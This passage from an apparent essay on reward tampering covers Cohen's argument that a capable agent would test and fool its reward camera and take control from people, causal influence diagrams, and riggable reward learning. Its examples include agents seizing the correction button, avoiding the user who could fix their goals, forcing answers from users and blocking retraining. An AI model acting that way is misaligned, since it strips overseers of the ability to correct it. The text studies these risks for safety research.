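The fourth premise is that the agent gives up little reward by running the test. Cohen argues that a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually think of such a test. How much reward is worth giving up depends on the odds and on how long the agent expects to keep working.

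Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step under both models. Fooling the camera earns 1 a step if the proximal model is true and 0 if the distal model is true. A test settles the matter but uses up one step, in which the agent earns nothing. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the proximal model, and n the number of steps it has left. If it never tests, it works honestly and expects

0.6 × n

If it tests first, it will fool the camera with probability p and work honestly otherwise, so it expects

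(n − 1) × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6) = (n − 1) × (0.6 + 0.4p)

The two are equal when n = 1 + 1.5/p, and for any longer horizon the test is worthwhile.

| Probability of the proximal model | Horizon at which the test breaks even | The same horizon at one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 steps | 16 seconds |
| 0.01 | 151 steps | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.001 | 1,501 steps | 25 minutes |
| One in a billion | 1.5 billion steps | 48 years |

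An agent can therefore think the proximal model very unlikely and still have good reason to test it. The calculation also omits the reward from the test step, which is 1 when the proximal model is true and the paper reads 1. Counting that reward lowers the first break-even point from 16 steps to 13.5. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability above 0.6, it does not need a separate test, because fooling the camera is already its best guess.

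If the agent discounts later rewards, so that each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the same analysis holds with 1/(1 − γ) in place of n. At p = 0.1, the test is worthwhile for any γ above 0.9375. An agent that cares about only its next few rewards would not run the test, which is why Cohen lists shortsighted agents as one possible remedy.

A long horizon does not always make a test worthwhile. Suppose there is a probability q that someone sees the test and switches the agent off for good. The agent would then lose all its future reward, and this loss grows with the horizon just as the gain does. Even with an unlimited number of steps, the agent will test only if q is below 1 in 16 when p is 0.1, or below 1 in 1,501 when p is 0.001. These thresholds are the reciprocals of the break-even horizons. So close supervision can deter an agent that thinks the proximal model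 is unlikely, provided the agent can't find a test that nobody notices.

Some tests also happen without any action by the agent. If a moth settles on the lens and makes the camera read the box's 3 as an 8, the agent only has to notice which number its reward matched. So the agent can still learn what its reward tracks even if a designer prevents it from touching the channel.

### Telling the agent that some rewards do not count

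The break-even horizon depends heavily on p, so a designer might try to lower it. One of the interviewers suggested covering the lens a few times during training and telling the agent that the rewards it got then were not real.

The designers need a way to tell the agent which rewards don't count, and Cohen supposes that they press a button whenever one doesn't. The distal model stays the same. The proximal model gains a clause, so that the reward is now what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. While somebody is pressing it, the model can predict any reward, because the agent receives no valid reward that could contradict the prediction. The labelled examples therefore make the proximal model longer to state but don't refute it.

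A longer model is less probable, so this helps somewhat. If the clause takes ten bits to describe, the proximal model's probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.0001, and the break-even horizon rises from 16 steps to about 13,800. At one step a second, the designers have gained less than four hours. Collecting more examples wouldn't lower the probability further, because the same clause accounts for one covered lens or a thousand. The designers would need many different signals, each requiring its own clause.

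Cohen thinks moves like this might make the proximal model so complex that the agent would never consider it, and he would like people to investigate whether that is reasonable. But an agent that does adopt the more complex model has a new reason to interfere. If rewards stop counting while someone is pressing the button, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button.

### From a test to a catastrophe

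If the first four premises hold, the agent runs its experiment, drops the distal model and starts to care about what the camera sees. Cohen also concludes that the agent would take control of the world away from people to protect its reward, but this requires two more premises. The first is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably find a way to achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win. Here the game is a competition for resources, which the agent would use to fortify its camera and people would use to grow food.

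An agent could have reason to take over the world even if its reward depends on only one camera. The interviewers asked why the agent couldn't just seal the room and hold up pieces of paper, or change the number in its own memory. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so neither would bring high reward for long. Even with people out of the way, a comet might threaten its reward. If more resources would raise the agent's chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, it would seek them, because its goal sets no probability that counts as high enough.

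It is much less certain that any agent could win such a contest than that it would look behind the camera. The interviewers pointed out that large, well-organized groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Using other AI systems to guard the agent would not reassure Cohen, because if they also care about reward, the agent can offer to secure their reward too. He also doubts that a farsighted agent would tamper in small, visible ways first, because if it were caught, it would lose everything that came later. But neither of the last two premises is necessary for the more modest conclusion that an agent will fool its camera where nobody is likely to notice or mind.

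### Whether training produces agents that want reward

All of this assumes that the agent wants reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, who developed the idea in conversations with Quintin Pope, argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that want it. On his account, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen the computations that led to the agent's last actions, and the trained agent need not represent that number, let alone pursue it.

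The podcast Hear This Idea illustrated this with dogs. A dog trained with treats may come to want treats and raid the cupboard for them. If a breeder instead picks the best performer from every litter, the resulting dogs may be very good at the trick without knowing that anyone was selecting them.

Turner's own example is a robot that puts trash into a can while a person presses a button to reinforce it. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button reinforces it and that it could press the button itself. Turner questions why it would, since a press would only strengthen the habit of pressing, which is of no use to a robot that wants trash in the can. The robot also has some reason to avoid the button, because it might no longer care about trash after pressing it.

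Cohen replied with the example of an agent that keeps landing in new video games. The agent has to treat some observation as evidence of what it should be doing, such as the score or a user who says "perfect, that's great". Whether or not anyone calls that observation reward, it reaches the agent through some physical channel that the agent can interfere with. Cohen also asked how an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to collect it.

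Cohen thinks the disagreement about chess is largely verbal. Turner's side would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it highlights how strong a bias the program must have to be so sure. An agent that settles on one reading of its past rewards will also do badly when circumstances change. In one common example, a game character has always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen, until one day the star is on the left. Cohen says a capable agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible, the star or the right-hand edge, and correct itself as soon as it saw whether the reward came.

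Turner also points to evolution, which selected our ancestors for the number of their descendants and produced people who mostly don't think about that number. He concludes that selecting for something need not produce a creature that pursues it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and hasn't finished, and has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. He argues that a learning algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks and train its agent for it in advance.

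Turner and Cohen are partly describing different kinds of agent. Turner later limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and give it no model of the world to plan with. He accepts that AIXI would maximize reward. Cohen's premises describe an agent that builds models of where reward comes from and plans with them, which is much closer to AIXI. In 2025 Turner also withdrew his argument that an agent would acquire its main goals before it knew what reward was. A language model has already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing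 the task without getting reward.

### Experiments an agent might refuse

An agent could also satisfy Cohen's first premise and still refuse the test. A commenter on one of Cohen's essays described a monk who understands that narcotics would feel better than any meditation he has experienced. The monk could easily test this hypothesis, but he chooses not to because he also understands that he would come to want narcotics instead of the things he values now.

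Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motives don't matter. If it refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes, and then pursues success, it is optimizing reward for practical purposes, whether out of ambition or because it likes games. This answers a critic who thinks an agent might chase high scores just for fun, but not the example of the monk, who isn't chasing the score. Cohen's better reply is that people don't get all their goals from reinforcement. Many are innate. Most people, for example, feel attracted to others before they have any experience of romance. People don't need to learn these innate goals from a signal, so a monk's self-restraint is poor evidence about an agent that can learn its goals only from one.

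Byrnes (2025) thinks that even an agent trained wholly by reward could behave like the monk. He argues this in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton, and in the discussion below it. Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of AI agents to learn mostly from their own experience. The agents' rewards would come from measurable things in the world, such as a user's heart rate, step count or exam results, and the user's feedback would adjust how the system combines them. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably look like this, but he thinks the plan for controlling it will fail. For example, an agent rewarded for counted steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker.

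The agents Byrnes has in mind choose their plans with a value function, a learned estimate of how good a situation is. Reward can correct this function only after the agent has acted, so the agent scores an untried plan with the value function it already has. Byrnes compares this to how people treat a highly addictive drug. Many avoid it even though they know it would be very rewarding, because the idea of becoming addicted seems bad to them now. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their reward function to agree with their present values.

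An agent of this kind might take control of one step in the reward channel without tampering with the steps after it. Suppose it gets a reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall that is wired to the computer. Byrnes expects the agent to want the button pressed and to seize the button if it can. But it won't necessarily break open the wall and short the wire, even if it knows exactly how buttons work, because it has come to value button presses. Shorting the wire would destroy the button and make the agent stop caring about it.

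The earlier calculation gives a different result for this agent. If the proximal model is true, the agent will receive a reward of 1 a step from fooling the camera, but its present value function may rate doing so at 0 however likely the model is. By that valuation, the test loses 0.6 and gains nothing at any horizon. Cohen's result depends on an agent that judges a plan by the reward it will receive, whereas Byrnes's agent judges a plan by its present values. A designer can also deliberately build an agent that judges plans by what it values now, by having it evaluate the future with its present reward function.

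A commenter objected that this balance is delicate. A simple agent would be content with a video of someone pressing the button, a smarter one would insist on the real button, and one smarter still might look past the button to the wire. Byrnes replied that continual learning would steer the agent away from the video, because no reward follows it and the agent learns that it isn't the real thing. But reward does follow if the agent tries the wire, so the same process would steer it away from the button. Byrnes accepts that the agent would then be hooked. It holds back only while it has no experience of getting reward this way, and an accident, such as a moth on the camera lens, could give it some.

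Ordinary training may also provide the experience a little at a time. An agent can avoid situations where reward and task differ greatly if they are rare and it recognizes them in advance. But if people grade its work and tend to score flattering answers a little too highly, reward and task differ slightly in almost every episode. The agent can earn a bit more reward each time by thinking about the grader, and it will gradually learn to do so unless something else in the training counteracts this.

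An agent that refuses to test its reward may still not do what its designers want. Byrnes's agent leaves the wire alone, but it takes the button from the people who were supposed to press it. Pope expected that even an AI with no interest in reward would probably want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. In both cases the designers lose the means of correcting the agent. The monk has a good reason to turn down the narcotics, but it would also apply to a medicine that changed his values for the better.

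## What causal influence diagrams say about interfering with the reward

Byrnes's agent leaves the wire alone because of how it happens to judge its plans. A designer would rather choose how an agent judges plans and know in advance what it will have reason to interfere with. Causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and several co-authors have developed since 2019, are a tool for this. Arrows in the diagrams show what can affect what, and a designer can sometimes prove from the arrows alone that an agent has nothing to gain by influencing some part of its reward channel.

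### How to read the arrows

A diagram has a square for each decision the agent makes, a diamond for each utility (a quantity the agent tries to maximize, usually the reward at one step), and a circle for anything else that can vary, such as where a camera points. A solid arrow means one thing can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an information link, means the agent knows the value at the arrow's start when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a process with several steps needs a new set of nodes for each step.

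*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The program's utility is the person's fitness, which depends on the calories and on physical activity. The program can't observe the activity, but it does observe a fitness tracker's step count, which depends on the activity and on the tracker's firmware.

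An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and if this in turn raises its reward. Effects travel only along arrows, so influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

The direction of the mopping robot's camera lies on such a path, because the robot can turn the camera, the camera determines the image, and the image determines the reward. If nothing that counts toward the reward depends on the wear on the robot's mop, that wear is not on such a path, and the robot causes it only as a side effect.

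Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that this rule cannot be tightened for a single decision. They compare the utility an agent expects from its best policy with what it would expect if X alone responded to a different decision. The two are always equal if there is no path through X, but if there is one, they differ for some choice of numbers. In one example, a program earns reward when a user clicks on the posts it chooses. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to manipulate the opinions. The designers can remove this path by instead rewarding the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the change no longer affects the reward.

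A second rule covers nodes that affect the utility only through the agent's own later actions. The only reason to influence such a node is to make it more informative about something else. The step count, for instance, changes the person's fitness only by changing the calorie program's advice. The program would benefit from better firmware, which makes the count more accurate, but not from fixing the count at 10,000, which would make the advice worse without making anyone fitter. If the designers rewarded the program for the step count itself, however, the count would affect the utility directly, and the program would have an incentive to fix it at 10,000.

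The second rule separates the two halves of Cohen's argument about the camera and the sheet of paper. Apart from the reward the agent receives during the test, the result matters only because it affects what the agent does next, so the agent runs the test for information. When the agent later covers the lens permanently, it directly controls the image, which determines the reward. A design that removes the direct path also removes most of the reason for the test, because the agent could not use the result to get more reward.

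### Rocks, diamonds and a reward function on the floor

Everitt and colleagues compare designs in a small gridworld, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area by walking against them. Its task is to gather diamonds. Two tiles on the floor hold the parameters of its reward function:

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on its tile. They start the wrong way round, so the agent gets reward for rocks. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters. The designers expect the agent to visit the user and keep off the parameter tiles, and they count anything else as tampering.

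| State of the parameters | Reward for one diamond | Reward for one rock | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After a visit to the user | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After stepping on the diamond tile only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The parameters lie on a path from the agent's first action to its next reward, so a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to change them. In the gridworld, the best such agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. It would have a reason to do this unless every state already earned the maximum reward.

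### Judging the future by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2007 while designing Gödel machines, which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent score imagined futures with the reward function it has now. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that step. At step k, the two agents maximize

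standard agent: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

agent that optimizes its current reward function: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

With the initial parameters, the second agent assigns a value of 0 to a future with one rock and one diamond in the goal area, regardless of how the tiles are set by then. It therefore gains nothing directly by flipping a tile.

But the reward function can still change between steps, and the agent may then undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area, then meet the user and take the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. When it plans, it can either consider such goal changes or ignore them.

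An agent that considers future changes to its reward function predicts that it will later act on whatever reward function it has by then. Its first action affects the reward parameters, which affect its second action, which affects how many rocks end up in the goal area. It currently cares about that number, so it has reason to keep its reward function as it is. In the gridworld, it gathers rocks and avoids the parameter tiles, so it never changes its reward function to get more reward. It also avoids the user, the only person who could correct the designers' mistake.

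Suppose an agent ignores the possibility that its goal will change, and plans as if it will always choose by its present reward function. In the causal influence diagram, no path leads from the future reward parameters to the rewards this agent optimizes, so it has no instrumental goal to influence those parameters. In the gridworld, it sets out to gather rocks and doesn't avoid the user, who corrects the parameters. It then gathers diamonds, as intended.

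This good result depends partly on the layout of the room. The agent has no reason to avoid the user or look for her, so if she stood in a far corner it would go on gathering rocks. It would also walk across a parameter tile that lay on its shortest route. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or lets the user change it.

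Ordinary learning algorithms may respond differently to interruptions by an operator. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent will make its best choice afterwards, while Sarsa uses the choice the agent actually makes. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning ignores interruptions and that Sarsa does not. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that one generalization of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning in the long run, so a designer can't assume that every algorithm that learns from its own actual choices will behave like Sarsa, and has to check each one separately.

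### Altering the reward function to see how the user reacts

The results for both agents depend on Everitt and colleagues leaving certain arrows out of their diagrams, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the world.

| Assumption | What it means | Which agent's result needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Both |
| State-based | The reward depends on the state of the world, not on what the reward function has become | Both |
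| Uninformative | The reward function carries no information about how the world works | The agent that considers later changes of goal |

The assumption that the agent's reward function is private fails if others can read it. The agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

The uninformative assumption fails if the user's changes to the reward function reveal something the agent wants to know. Suppose the agent gathers rocks and doesn't know whether the user comes in at night and takes some. It could flip a parameter in the evening, when it has nothing left to do, and check the tile in the morning. If somebody has flipped the parameter back, the agent knows it has to guard its rocks.

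This agent alters its reward function purely as an experiment. It has no other use for the new function, and it risks its later self acting on it. By the second rule, it does this for information, because the user's correction helps it only through its actions the next day. The agent that ignores later changes of goal has no such motive, because it plans as if it will never see its future reward functions.

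The experiment also shows that a designer can't judge the danger only by asking whether the agent would prefer a different reward function. An agent that wouldn't may still interfere with its current one to learn about the people who maintain it.

### A direct learner has reason to ask, and to keep asking

Another design, the direct learner, has no fixed reward function. It tries to maximize the intended reward, which it never observes, and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about that reward. It can't tamper with the intended reward function, because that function isn't stored anywhere it can reach. It can influence the evidence, but the evidence affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. This conclusion depends on versions of the same three assumptions, applied to the user's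 data instead of the reward function.

In the gridworld, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to her as soon as it can, learns that she wants diamonds, and gathers them. If there were also an untrustworthy source of instructions, the agent would not learn from it.

That seems close to ideal, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that wants better information can end up interrogating the user by force. Suppose the agent initially thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and each step earns 1 if it gathers the right thing and −1 if not. A polite question gets a correct answer 80% of the time, so the agent can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 a step, or 60 over 100 steps. If relentless questioning takes 20 steps and gets a correct answer 95% of the time, the agent can expect 0.9 a step over the remaining 80, or 72, so it will choose relentless questioning.

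The intended reward presumably gives some weight to the user's distress, and a direct learner that knew this would take her distress into account. But if all its hypotheses about the reward involve only rocks and diamonds, none of them gives any weight to her distress.

The designer also has to tell the agent how the user's answers relate to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never sees the intended reward. Designers commonly assume that people are roughly rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption doesn't describe answers the agent has distorted, so the agent may take a distorted answer for a sincere one. If the designer's model is wrong in the other direction, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A related design is meant to avoid the problem by using the reward function the user would have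 chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that works for a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know, when each of them sees only part of the world. If the person always picks whatever gives her the most immediate reward, the assistant's best move may be to interfere with what she can see, because her choice then reveals what she prefers. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or has a way to tell the assistant her preferences. So a designer may be able to prevent an invasive experiment by giving the assistant an easier way to learn her preferences.

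### Pictures on the lens

The designs that protect the reward function don't protect its input. The simulated world where an agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its lens is another version of this gridworld. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area, and it adds a picture by stepping on a special tile. An agent that optimizes its current reward function still has reason to add pictures, because they can increase its reward without changing the function.

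The diagram also shows why an agent has less motive to interfere with a camera that it shares with its reward function. One path runs from the image straight to the reward, which gives the agent a motive to fake diamonds. Another runs from the image through the agent's next action to a later reward, which gives it a motive to keep the image accurate. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step without faking images, and would earn 4 per step with fake images once it reaches the goal area. If the fake images also hide the route there, the agent gains from them only if it has a better than one in four chance of reaching the goal area without seeing the way. A shared camera therefore gives little protection once the agent has memorized the route.

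One solution is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, the reward function can give reward only for that sequence. In the gridworld, it would reward the agent for going one step up, then right, and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues say this may be impractical, because anyone who knew the right sequence could simply program it.

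Their other solution develops Hibbard's idea of defining utility on the agent's model of the world. An agent that plans with such a model summarizes what it has seen in a belief state, which it uses to predict what it will see next. A belief-based reward function is computed from this belief state instead of the camera image. If the agent has taped up a picture, it knows the diamond is fake, so its belief about the goal area doesn't change and neither does its reward.

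The agent can now interfere with a different part of its reward channel, the model that produces its beliefs. Suppose the model stores 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function returns the first number. If engineers retrain the model and it then stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1 although nothing in the room has changed. An agent that considers such changes may therefore try to prevent the retraining. An agent that ignores them has no reason to interfere, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

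This solves the problem only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly and the beliefs keep track of the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamonds only if they will sometimes affect those observations. In the gridworld they do, because the agent's view is clear at the start and a fifth picture removes the other four. If a fake image were permanent and perfect, the model could predict every observation without tracking the real diamonds.

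Finding out what the agent believes may be the harder part. One obvious method, training the agent to answer questions about the world and rewarding correct answers, cannot guarantee honest ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this using causal influence diagrams, assuming that whoever checks the answers is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one that says what the checker would believe instead of what it believes itself.

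Both kinds of agent count the diamonds correctly when there are no pictures on the lens. When four pictures are up and the goal area is empty, the honest agent reports no diamonds, while the other reports four if that is what the checker would see. A belief-based reward that relied on the second agent's reports would again reward the agent for putting up pictures. Friedl and colleagues show that if the checker's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will give the checker's answer. Their impossibility result covers only training that judges an agent by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that read beliefs from inside the program.

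### Cutting the agent off from later rewards

Two papers from 2025 remove paths in the diagram by making the agent shortsighted. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. They prove that the agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing after that. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control the states and rewards at every later step.

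This matters for tampering that takes more than one step. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' simulations, an agent can block a camera and then score twice instead of once. Ordinary training produced this strategy, but their training method did not. They acknowledge that the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

This agent, like the shortsighted agents that Cohen lists as a remedy, has no motive of its own to run experiments. It will still experiment if the overseer approves, or if the training method makes it act at random.

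*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses shortsightedness to build goals that accept correction. Each action comes in two versions, one that rejects updates to the agent's goal and one that accepts them. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward, which is

(value of the action under the old goal if the agent rejects updates) + (δ if it accepts them)

where δ is a small positive number. Suppose a robot that rejects updates can expect 10 from walking straight to its target, or 9 if it first takes a detour to disable its shutdown signal. Under the old goal, accepting updates and walking straight might be worth only 2, because the robot would be shut down on the way. Under the new goal it is worth 10 + δ, which is more than any alternative. The agent that ignores later changes of goal is indifferent to correction, whereas this one slightly prefers it.

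### What the diagrams leave out

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suspect that where the graph permits an incentive, almost any choice of numbers will produce one. The graph still doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The mopping robot that gained 1.4 over 100 steps by tilting its camera would have the same diagram if the gain were 50.

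The proofs also depend on the diagram's arrows being correct. The designer has to know how the parts of the world are connected, and an agent that experiments may find a connection missing from the diagram, like the bug in Super Mario, or create a new one. These diagrams represent such changes poorly because their structure is fixed in advance.

The strongest theorems cover a single decision. A designer can apply them to an agent that acts repeatedly by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or by assuming a policy for the later steps. A complete rule for value of information exists for diagrams with several decisions if the agent remembers enough of what it knew earlier. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) works toward extending the rule to the remaining cases.

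The most serious omission for an agent that explores is accidents. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary agent barges them into a river to get past. The agent no longer has an incentive to do this if it evaluates its plans as if the person's position could not change, so it takes the long route. But if it also acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short route because the way is clear.

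They point out that optimizing the current reward function is an instance of the same method, with the reward function in place of the person. So the gridworld agent that ignores later changes to its goal has the same weakness. If it steps on the rock tile by chance after the user has corrected its parameters, both parameters will be +1. It will then gather rocks along with diamonds and will have no reason to go back to the user.

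Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making people type out a command before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop deliberate deletion. Removing an agent's incentive to tamper addresses deliberate tampering but leaves accidental tampering possible. A designer can cover a switch to prevent accidental changes, but people's preferences are harder to protect. In the researchers' simulation of a program that recommends articles, users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the program's incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences, but some drift remained even when the program chose articles at random.

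## Learning a goal from people when the question affects the answer

The recommendation program changed its users' interests even when it had no incentive to. This matters more if the program also learns from them what its goal should be. Every question it asks and every article it shows is then an experiment on its own reward, and how it runs the experiment may affect the result. The post *Rigged reward learning* gives the example of a household robot with a switch that sets its task to tidying or cooking. A person is supposed to set the switch, but cooking earns more reward, so the robot has reason to set the switch to "cook" itself or to manipulate the person's choice.

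### Learning a goal and choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out how to distinguish an agent that learns its goal from one that chooses it. They consider an agent that learns its reward function and maximizes it at the same time, over a single life. Let h be the complete record of the agent's actions and observations. A reward-learning process ρ takes such a history and returns a probability for each candidate reward function R:

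P(R | h, ρ)

This definition is very broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduced the paper, notes that the definition even covers an agent that writes down its own reward function.

The post uses a coin to show what proper learning requires. Someone has already tossed the coin, and the agent's reward function depends on which side is up. If the agent doesn't look, it stays at 50-50 between heads and tails. If it looks, it will become certain, but beforehand it expects either result equally, so looking doesn't favour either answer. But if the agent can turn the coin to heads, it can decide the answer in advance rather than learn it.

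Armstrong and colleagues call a process unriggable if the agent can't push it in a chosen direction like this. To make the idea exact, they average the candidate reward functions after a history, weighting each by its probability:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the agent's life, the expected final value of e(h) is the same for every policy the agent could follow. Otherwise it is riggable.

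A stronger condition is that the agent only discovers facts about its environment. Let μ be a possible environment and ξ the agent's prior over environments. Let η be a rule that gives, for each environment, the probability that each reward function is the right one there. The process is uninfluenceable if some η exists such that, for every history and every reward function,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

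where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's actions can then change what it knows about its environment, but not which reward function goes with that environment. If no such η exists, the process is influenceable. The direct learner, which treats what people say as evidence about a reward it never sees, is one attempt to build an uninfluenceable process.

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The learning process is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child expects the parents to say.

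| What the child expects | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be banker or doctor | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals which world the child is in. If they disagree and the child knows what each will say, the child chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask.

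In the middle case, the child can't make "banker" a more likely answer by choosing which parent to ask, because each parent has an even chance of saying it. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, and a child who asks the father becomes equally certain about medicine. Each certainty is justified only if that career really is right in that world. No rule η can make both right in the same world, so the child isn't discovering a fact about the world.

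### How an unriggable process can still go wrong

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect to shift its beliefs about a fact in a chosen direction by investigating it. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that some uninfluenceable process, over a large enough set of environments, has the same average reward functions and therefore the same best policy.

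This equivalence is less reassuring than it seems, because the matching process can require reward functions unlike anything the parents said. For the child with two independent parents, when both would say banker, the right reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

A chess example shows how an agent can exploit an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function rewards a win for that colour. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The test for riggability doesn't detect this because it depends only on the average reward function, not on which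 colour the agent is playing when it gets each one.

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father doctor. The banker reward function gives 10 for a banker, the doctor reward function gives 1 for a doctor, and both subtract 1 if the agent asks the mother. The agent asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But asking the father would have been better under either function, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this if it plans optimally. They also prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that the best policy does.

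### Asking the father or the mother

An experiment tested these ideas in a gridworld of four by three squares. From its starting square, the agent can reach a pile of money one step up, a stethoscope one step down, its father one step to the left, or its mother two steps to the right. The money gives a reward of 10 if the agent's goal is to be a banker, and the stethoscope gives 1 if its goal is to be a doctor. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the agent visits determines which goal it has. If it visits neither, it treats the two goals as equally likely.

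The researchers trained a standard agent, which uses this process unchanged, and a counterfactual agent, whose goal is always what the mother would say. They ran each setup 1,000 times.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (riggable) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
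| Both doctor (riggable) | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either (unriggable but influenceable) | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but unknown (uninfluenceable) | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks the mother even though it can already predict that she will say banker, because the learning process counts only answers the agent has heard. Visiting her and coming back takes five turns instead of one, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 whichever career is right.

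In the second case, the agent refuses to ask because it knows both parents would say doctor, which would leave it little to gain. As long as it asks nobody, it can count half the value of the money, for a total of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. But the money is worth nothing to a doctor, so it really gets −0.1.

In the third result, the agent asks the father because he is closer, and it loses reward when the mother would have disagreed. Her answer counts as correct only because the researchers chose a visit to her as the standard for judging both agents. If they had chosen a visit to the father, the same behaviour would have earned the full 5.2. The failures in the two riggable cases don't depend on this choice.

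### What people would have said

The counterfactual agent shows how a designer can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a fixed policy π, such as staying on the charger or going straight to the mother. For each environment, the right reward function is then whatever the original process would have inferred if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

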